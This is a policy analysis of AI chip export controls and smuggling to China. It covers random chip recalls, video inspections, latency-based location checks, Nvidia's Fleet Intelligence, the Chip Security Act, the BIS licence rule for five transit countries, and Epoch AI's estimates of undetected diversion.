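A register would also let the regulator ask for a particular chip. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers at random and require the owners to get those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within a short time, such as 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would compare each chip's identifiers with the records and send it back. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

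The deadline is short so that any chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country. Air cargo can travel between China and Malaysia in a day, so a 24-hour deadline would give more assurance than a 48-hour one. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the chip.

The burden on data centres should be small, since they replace faulty chips anyway. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. BIS could lend owners a substitute while it examined their chip. Newer machines may be harder to deal with, because a 72-chip Blackwell rack holds its chips in trays of four, so the owner might have to remove a whole tray.

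A few requests can expose a large diversion. If 37 per cent of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips really were missing, seven random requests would have had a 96 per cent chance of naming at least one of them:

1 − 0.63^7 = 0.96

The method would also have worked on chips in warehouses, since a chip needs no electricity to travel by courier.

Small diversions are much harder to find this way. If a data centre with 10,000 chips lost three eight-chip servers, 24 chips would be missing. The regulator would have to call in nearly 1,200 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the missing chips, and no working data centre would accept that.

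The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the cost by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The main advantage for a treaty is that inspectors would not have to enter sites in non-signatory countries. A sales contract could require the buyer to send chips to a signatory's embassy in the same country. The local government could still forbid this, but it would have to intervene, whereas an inspection might need its permission from the start.

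### Video inspections

Video lets an auditor see a site without travelling there. In the first version, the company installs fixed cameras and the auditor watches through a secure connection. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq watched missile-engine test stands remotely.

Avellar and Grunewald would require each camera to hold a cryptographic certificate, so that the auditor knows which camera took each picture. They would also place each camera in view of another, and laser scanners could detect movement around the racks. Suitable equipment may be hard to buy, because the agency's cameras are not commercially available and Avellar and Grunewald found no confirmation that the off-the-shelf model they considered records its location or the time.

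In the second version, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular server or show a serial number chosen a moment earlier. Unexpected requests make it harder to use a prepared recording.

Both versions get a medium rating. They would show an empty room as clearly as a visit would, but a remote auditor can't touch a label or hear whether a machine is running. Fixed cameras are probably more useful after inspectors have visited and counted the servers, because the auditor then only has to watch for anyone removing them.

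### Locating a chip by its response time

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known location. It runs the cryptographic check that an inspector would run on site, but over a network, and times the chip's signed reply. The reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, the limit is:

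Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 kilometres per millisecond

A 10-millisecond round trip means at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the signature add delay. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a chip that replies slowly may be nearby too.

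The table applies the formula to a landmark in Singapore.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance | What the reply establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | The chip is in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Bangkok |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | It is still too close to be in Bangkok or on the Chinese mainland |
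| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | It could be in Hong Kong, or in Singapore on a slow connection |

Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of each. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

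The method is more useful in transit countries that are farther from China. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur is so far away that even a fairly slow reply would be reassuring. Hanoi, however, is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive in less than 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

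The software and landmarks for this method would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates by Brass and Aarne of less than $1 million to develop the software inside the chips, and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million is less than the value of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026. A regulator would also have to pay people to investigate chips that did not reply, which the estimates do not include.

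Low running costs would let the regulator check every chip, perhaps daily, instead of a sample. It could then notice if 24 chips went missing from a site with 10,000. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a site of that size would lose about 45 chips a year to ordinary faults, or roughly one a week, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate if 24 stopped responding on the same day.

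### Chips that do not reply

A chip can reply only when it is in a working server connected to a network, so a chip in a crate, a warehouse or a data centre with no outside connection cannot. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method would therefore not detect a diversion in transit. The regulator would learn nothing about a chip's journey from the factory to the first data centre, or from one data centre to the next.

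In the earlier example of 50 servers shipped from country A to country C, the chips would never reply if someone diverted them in B's free trade zone. If the buyer in C installed them and sold them a month later, they would reply for a month and then stop. Either way, the regulator would know that 400 chips were not replying, but not that they were in D. Their new owner could keep them offline and still use them to train models.

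Missing replies must therefore have consequences. A treaty could require every chip to first reply within, say, 30 days of delivery, and owners to announce any longer storage or planned shutdown. If one chip stopped replying, the regulator could ask the owner to send it in. If hundreds stopped at once, or never started, inspectors should visit quickly.

Such a rule might have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme sooner. If the buyer received servers by mid-May 2025 and sent them on to China, as prosecutors allege, the servers would have missed a 30-day deadline by mid-June, about two months before the auditors visited in August.

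A missing reply would not prove diversion, however, since the chips might be in a warehouse, as Nvidia said Megaspeed's were. Inspectors could check that explanation with a visit or some return requests. If the chips were in transit between countries, inspectors would depend on customs officers and the carrier's records, as they would without the software.

Like a stock count, location checks cannot show who is using a chip, so they would not reveal rentals to Chinese companies.

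### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has built part of such a system. In December 2025, it announced optional software for monitoring large groups of chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reported that Nvidia stressed that there was no hardware tracking technology, kill switch or backdoor. The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is generally available. A program on the customer's server sends data about the chips to an online service, and Nvidia uses cryptographic checks to confirm their integrity. The service also uses response delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

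On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

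The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which models it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News also cites a report that the cryptographic checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H100s and H200s in the Super Micro case, although researchers have shown a basic version of delay-based location on H100s.

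Nvidia's control of the system would be a weakness under a treaty, for the same reason as its control of the Megaspeed audit. The treaty's regulator would need to receive the signed replies directly and run some of the landmarks itself. Other chip designers, including Chinese ones, would have to build compatible checks into their products, or buyers could avoid the system by choosing another brand.

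### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require some form of location check. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

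The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or re-export. The mechanism need not be delay-based. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the department could choose just one of about four options, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a company might have time to prepare. The department could solve this by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

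In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia later decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory, which makes Foster's account more believable.

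Supporters also point to the H100 prototypes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect, but oppose the deployment that would provide that proof. Both sides have a point. A prototype shows that the measurement works, but not how many false alarms a million chips would produce. A trial in two or three transit countries could help estimate that number.

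In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the House version includes it too. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that a vote could follow that week. The act was not law as of that date.

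### Privacy, security and sovereignty

Customers may not want a foreign company or government to monitor their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that delay-based location protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. This is reasonable for the basic check, which shows only that a chip is working and roughly where it is. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power use and performance, which could reveal to competitors how busy a company's chips are. A treaty could require only the signed reply and leave the rest optional. It could also let inspectors look up individual serial numbers in the register without giving every member government the full list of owners.

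A second objection is that location features would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that they could introduce vulnerabilities into the systems the chips run. Nvidia made a related argument in 2025, saying "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025).

The risk depends on what the software can do. Before introducing the bill, Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. An attacker who took over that function could shut down a data centre, whereas one who took over a location check could mainly falsify or steal location data. But any new networked software can contain mistakes that attackers might use to reach the rest of the machine. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore limit the software's connection to other parts of the chip. Independent researchers should also be able to examine the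 code, and military sites that stay offline could accept visits instead.

Governments may also object on grounds of sovereignty. In mid-2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over security concerns. They cited unnamed US experts as saying the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors. Beijing later denounced the measures in the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

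Supporters of the bill reply that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The prospect of more exports could persuade a transit country that wants chips for its own data centres, but it offers nothing to a country the rules are meant to keep chips from.

A treaty would answer part of the sovereignty objection, because signatories would have agreed to the checks and could help run them. The treaty's technical body could own the landmarks, and chip owners could send chips to its local office instead of a US embassy. Non-signatories would not have agreed to the checks, and they could order companies on their territory to block the software or ignore return requests. Exporters in signatory states could then refuse to sell to those companies.

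## The US licence rule for five transit countries

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this by describing the five as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a separate part of the rule requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre renting large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other places under a US arms embargo, whichever country the data centre is in. It adds that US export controls did not previously bar this service.

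BIS issued the measure as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual round of public comments beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may still change. Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

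### What the licence adds

Sending a restricted chip from Malaysia to China already required a US licence, but smugglers evaded that requirement. Until November, a company in Malaysia could generally buy the chips without a licence unless it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The new rule requires the seller to tell BIS who the buyer is and get approval before shipping the chips to Malaysia. A Malaysian company also needs a licence to transfer chips to another Malaysian company, but the transfer creates no customs record, so BIS may learn of it only if the companies apply.

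An earlier check might have limited the alleged Super Micro scheme, because BIS could have asked the buyer, reportedly a Thai company, for proof of data centre space before the first large delivery. But an official who relied on the application alone might have accepted the false leases that the defendants allegedly produced.

The rule exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers chips under the exemption must report the transaction to BIS.

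A report gives BIS information but no chance to refuse the sale. If it included serial numbers and site addresses, inspectors could check whether the chips were still at those sites, but a report of quantities alone would just add to the cumulative totals BIS already has. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to put an American company at the top of their ownership chain. BIS would have to find out who really controlled it, and the long dispute over Megaspeed's ownership suggests this can be difficult.

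BIS also threatens to restrict imports from countries that "tolerate evasion", require more licences for chips, or lower these countries' status in the US export control system. It can also add the people and companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The Secretary of Commerce can extend the licence requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

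### Counting the routes

A list of five countries leaves smugglers with others to choose from. Suppose that chips can travel through any of n transit countries, with up to k stops and no more than one stop in each country. A smuggler who plans j stops has n choices for the first, n − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives n!/(n − j)! routes. The total, including the direct route with no stops, is:

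Routes = Σ n!/(n − j)!, for j from 0 to k

The table shows the result for up to three stops. Ten countries is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many countries smugglers could use.

| Number of stops | Routes with ten countries open | Routes with five countries open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 90 | 20 |
| 3 | 720 | 60 |
| Total | 821 | 86 |

Closing five of the ten countries removes 735 routes, or about 90 per cent. Smuggling may fall by less, because a single open route can carry many chips. A server of eight H100s weighs 130 kilograms, so 100,000 H100s in such servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes before packaging, or roughly 16 loads for a large cargo plane.

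A licence requirement for a country also doesn't block every shipment through it. If servers only change planes in Singapore on their way to a buyer in the Philippines, US rules treat them as an export to the Philippines, so the new requirement would probably not apply to the stop in Singapore. A smuggler could still use Singapore's airport if the paperwork named a buyer in another country. Malaysia's own permit rule covers transit, but only for some shipments.

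According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries that the United States treats as higher risks. Vietnam was in one of those groups in 2024, but restricted chips allegedly passed through it on their way to China that year despite the licence requirement.

### The weakest route

The number of routes matters less than the risk on the easiest one. If a stop catches a share c of smuggled cargo, the remaining 1 − c gets through. With three stops that work independently, the share that authorities catch somewhere on the way is:

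Caught = 1 − (1 − c)^3

If each of the three stops catches 20 per cent of the smuggled cargo that reaches it, together they catch 49 per cent. At 2 per cent each, they catch only 6 per cent. These rates are also illustrations, since there are no reliable figures for how much smuggled cargo any country catches.

A smuggler who loses 49 per cent of their cargo has to sell the rest for almost twice what it cost to break even, while one who loses 6 per cent needs a markup of only about 6 per cent. Fines and prison sentences would widen the difference.

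Suppose that five countries catch 20 per cent each and another five catch 2 per cent each. A smuggler who picked one stop at random would face an average risk of 11 per cent, but one who knew the rates would pick a weak country and face 2 per cent. Three stops in weak countries would carry less than a third of the risk of one stop in a strong country, and the extra stops would make the paperwork harder to follow.

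Better enforcement in the strong countries would not affect this smuggler. Better enforcement in four of the five weak countries would not either, as long as the fifth still caught only 2 per cent. A treaty regulator with a limited budget should therefore usually spend it where controls are weakest, even if more smuggled chips currently pass through another country.

### Whether smugglers would change routes

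This argument assumes that smugglers can freely reroute goods through other countries. Trade with Russia suggests that some can. After Western governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022, exports of many of the same goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, and some of those goods went on to Russia. But those traders were replacing a direct route with an indirect one. Chip smugglers already use indirect routes, and under the new rule they would have to switch from one transit country to another.

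Chip smugglers can use countries outside the five. C4ADS had traced shipments through two of them, Vietnam and India. There is weaker evidence that smugglers move when a hub tightens its controls. Singapore's arrests in February 2025 came about two months before the alleged Thai buyer's servers began going to China in large numbers. But the buyer had been placing large orders since the spring of 2024, so the arrests cannot explain why it started placing them.

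The evidence from Malaysia points the other way, if customs officials are right that one syndicate was behind both airport seizures. Smugglers may prefer an airport where they have contacts to a country where inspection is less likely but they know nobody.

The rule took effect in November 2026, so trade figures cannot yet show its impact. An analyst could later check whether server imports rose in countries outside the list, such as India and the Philippines. A rise could have a lawful cause, since developers may prefer to build data centres where they need no licence. Diversion would be more likely if imports grew much faster than the country's data centre capacity.

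BIS could respond by listing the new country, but its data would be months old. The allegations in the Super Micro case suggest that smugglers can move large numbers of servers within weeks.

Forcing smugglers out of the largest hubs could still make them easier to detect. An order for 10,000 H100s would not stand out in Malaysia, but the chips would take up a fifth of the data centre capacity in a country with only 50 megawatts.

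### What each country can see

A customs office records which country goods arrive from and which they leave for, but usually not the earlier or later legs of their journey. This limits the investigations into Megaspeed's chips. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether anyone re-exported the chips that entered Malaysia. In Indonesia, officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI requested, and found server racks without chips.

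If the exporter declared the chips correctly, Malaysia may be able to establish that some left the country, but not whether the next country was their final destination. The Indonesian officials could see that chips were missing from the racks, but they could not tell from this whether the chips were in China, in a warehouse or in another company's data centre. To connect the two findings, investigators would need to know whether both concerned the same chips.

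That requires an identifier that stays the same across countries, but most numbers on a shipment's papers change.

| Identifier | How long it lasts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Waybill number | One journey under one transport contract | A new carrier or freight company issues another number |
| Customs declaration number | One declaration in one country | The next customs office issues its own |
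| Owner's name | Until the next sale | Spellings vary, and front companies close |
| Server serial number | The life of the server | Declarations often omit it, and smugglers can swap labels |
| Chip's cryptographic identity | The life of the chip | Someone has to switch the server on to check it |

Serial numbers are probably the best choice for customs work, because an officer can read them without switching the server on. Countries could require them on every declaration of an AI server and send them to a shared database. If a server licensed for Malaysia appeared on an export declaration in Indonesia, the database would alert both governments. Servers declared as "components" would not trigger an alert, but if officers later opened the crate, they could look up the serial numbers to find where the servers were last recorded.

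By the route formula, if two of the ten countries refuse to share their records, only 401 of the 821 routes avoid both. Without a common identifier, authorities could then follow a shipment from end to end on fewer than half of the routes.

Serial numbers would close some of the gaps. A server that passed through a country that shared no data could be recognised in the next country that shared its data. The gap would remain only if the last stop before the forbidden destination was one of the two countries that refused to share, which is true of 164 routes, or 20 per cent. This assumes honest declarations, and smugglers who understood the system would choose one of those 164 routes.

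### The choice of countries

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for publishing no country-by-country evidence for its list. Some evidence is already public for three of the countries: the fraud charges in Singapore, the airport seizures in Malaysia and the reports of a Thai buyer in the Super Micro case. The case for Indonesia is weaker and rests mostly on Megaspeed's imports and the empty racks. Much of this evidence consists of allegations, but it explains why BIS might want to examine sales to these countries more closely.

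Brazil's place on the list is harder to explain because it does not appear in any of these cases. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, US officials may be more worried about who will use the chips in Brazil than about smugglers there. BIS may also have intelligence that it cannot publish. But Brazil's government cannot tell what it would have to do to get off the list if it does not know why the country is on it.

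*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, which became public on 8 November. BIS does not name Megaspeed as the cause. Officials probably did not write the whole 132-page rule in a week, so the scandal may have hastened its publication rather than prompted it.

### Whether BIS can enforce it

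Bureaucracy Times also questions whether more licensing would reduce diversion as much as better enforcement of the existing rules. Licensing and enforcement compete for at least some of the same staff. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 financial year to control exports of all dual-use products. The Trump administration's request for 2027 would more than double this, but that may still not be enough.

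BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024. Suppose it granted 300 licences a year for the five countries and wanted to inspect the buyer under each licence twice a year. Each officer would have to make 50 visits a year, or about one a week, in addition to checking buyers of machine tools, aircraft parts and other goods. Because the officers are spread around the world, those in Southeast Asia would have to make far more than 50. If BIS hired people only to process applications, its paperwork would improve, but it would learn little more about where the chips were.

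Exporters also need to understand what they must report. Powers argues in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep compliance manageable. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so exporters will take their questions to an agency that was not its main author.

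EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled the earlier investigation in Singapore, and that House Democrats have asked for records.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The better argument for the five-country licence is that BIS can refuse a suspicious sale with a single decision while the chips are still within its reach, whereas finding them after they have been diverted may take years and the help of several governments. Even a small agency could use this power well if it concentrated on unusually large orders from new companies.

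### Pressure and cooperation

The threat of consequences may have had some effect. Ang reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment", and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. About a week after the rule appeared, Singapore was setting up an enforcement mechanism with the United States. But Malaysia had announced its check on re-exports before the rule appeared, and the Indonesian raid took place earlier in the year. Publicity and ordinary requests for help can therefore also produce cooperation.

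Punishing countries for smuggling on their territory could also make the smuggling harder to detect. Malaysia's seizures are public evidence that smugglers were using Kuala Lumpur's airport, but a country that never inspected shipments would produce no such evidence. If BIS counted seizures against a country, governments would have a reason to stop inspecting shipments. A treaty could avoid this by guaranteeing that members would not lose access to chips because of smuggling they found and promptly reported themselves.

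Transit countries also have reason to see the US rule as unfair. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects it to impose strict licensing on local data centre operators in Singapore and give American ones exemptions. Singapore's ministries are asking the United States how to arrange "trusted access" for the local operators. The press release announcing the rule is dated 15 November, the same date as the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and Singapore both signed.

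The 2025 draft treaty would offer more in return. Its presumption of approval applies to transfers between all members, so a cloud company would not be disadvantaged by having its headquarters in Singapore.

A treaty might also last longer than a US rule. The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. The system would have left smugglers with fewer places to buy chips without a licence, but a transit country that had hired inspectors to comply with it would have seen the policy change within four months. A treaty that members can leave only with a year's notice gives them a better reason to invest in enforcement.

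Pressure works much faster than negotiation, however. BIS put its rule into effect within days, while a treaty could take years to negotiate. The last countries to join could also be the hardest to persuade. If ten transit countries shared the smuggling trade equally and nine joined and ended their share, the tenth could attract all of it and earn ten times as much. Members would probably have to threaten that country with the same loss of chips and trade that the United States threatens now.

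The draft treaty would at least make that threat easier to carry out, because it permits exports only to members instead of listing dangerous destinations. Under the US rule, a front company can set up in an unlisted country and receive chips there without a licence. The treaty would prohibit those shipments, so smugglers would have to divert chips from a member state, where inspectors could examine the seller's records and count the remaining chips.

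## Estimating how many chips go undetected

Nobody can directly count the chips that get past export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he adds that no company can stop smuggling alone and that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

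### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts from 12 cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, and leaves out attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the total.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's buyer | 80,000 | 141,000 |
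| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the total. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then takes off about another 20 per cent for inaccurate reports. With the midpoint of each range, the calculation is roughly:

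(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 150,000

The next step is to divide the confirmed number of smuggled chips by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that authorities or reporters have noticed. The table shows how the estimated total changes with the detection rate if the confirmed number is 150,000.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
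| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 | 37,500 |

Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25 per cent. Its model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input to produce a range of results. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that interval is about nine times the bottom, and uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce an eightfold difference.

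The report's main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate, since a higher detection rate means fewer hidden chips. Readers can't tell from the published results which range the simulation used, because the other inputs vary too.

### Where the 25 per cent comes from

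Nobody has measured a detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It considers those crimes more like chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because investigators who identify an offender can often work out their earlier offences. That seems right for a company with invoices and bank records, but less so for a trader who sells a few dozen chips for cash.

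The detection rate for offenders can also differ greatly from the detection rate for chips. Suppose one ring moves 80,000 chips and 100 small rings move 800 each. If the police catch only the large ring, they have found one ring in 101 but half the chips.

This matters because the known total is concentrated in two large operations. If authorities had found 25 per cent of the largest operations, there would be six more of similar size. That is possible, but each would have needed billions of dollars' worth of servers, and it would be surprising if all six had escaped notice. The undetected chips could instead have moved in smaller lots. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, and it would take almost 190 orders of that size to account for 450,000 undetected H100-equivalents.

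The rate also depends on who is looking and how much funding they have. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments in trade records, and its *Covert Compute* (2026) argues that finding any such cases in open records points to a larger problem. At $31,000 per H100, those shipments would amount to about 430 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's 660,000. Prosecutors and informants can find much more, but they need funding. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases. By comparison, BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

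### Repeated shipments

With a detection rate of 25 per cent, customs officers may not stop a quarter of the chips, because one discovery can expose earlier shipments that got through. If each shipment independently has a chance p of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one of k shipments is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2 per cent per shipment, 50 shipments give a 64 per cent chance. Police who then seize the smuggler's files may learn about all 50. If the smuggler carried on regardless of seizures, however, officers would stop only one shipment in 50 on average. The last column of the table assumes instead that the first discovery ends the operation immediately.

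| Shipments planned | Chance of at least one discovery | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 9 |
| 50 | 64% | 31 |
| 100 | 87% | 42 |

Even on that assumption, most of the 50 shipments arrive. In practice more would arrive, because investigators may take months to connect one seizure to a company's other sales. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million went to China within weeks, several months before BIS asked for a hold.

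Smugglers can reduce the risk by using a new front company for each shipment, so that the discovery of one shipment doesn't expose the others. Shipments' chances of being caught also may not be independent. If a smuggler has bribed the officer who chooses which crates to open, the fiftieth shipment may be as safe as the first.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second method looks at sales in China, where the chips end up. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the computer hardware outlet GamersNexus, found middlemen, users and independent repair shops, and concluded that in China the trade is "just a market".

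In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One of these sellers described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. *Written Testimony*, which Allen gave to a House committee, cites interviews with participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the 2,400-chip order, the eight networks' deals would amount to at least 16,000 H100s.

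The method multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, and then allows for chips that buyers import without a middleman:

Smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. Multiplying typical values from those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 82 per cent of chips pass through sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. But 38 sellers with 204 chips each would sell fewer than 8,000, and 150 sellers with 12,000 each would sell 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the gap between them shows how uncertain an estimate based on the press reports is.

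The range for 2025 is wider, from 20 to 200 sellers, because fewer reporters counted them that year. Epoch AI also allowed for larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, including almost $400 million through one company. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

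Sellers' claims are weak evidence of volume. A seller may exaggerate to attract customers, and if one broker sells to another, reporters who add up their sales will count the same chip twice. The 132 listings that CNAS found on three Chinese online marketplaces implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

### Combining the two results

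Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the known cases because some of them rest on indictments with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the other set's 700,000 than to the 530,000 from the known cases, despite the weighting.

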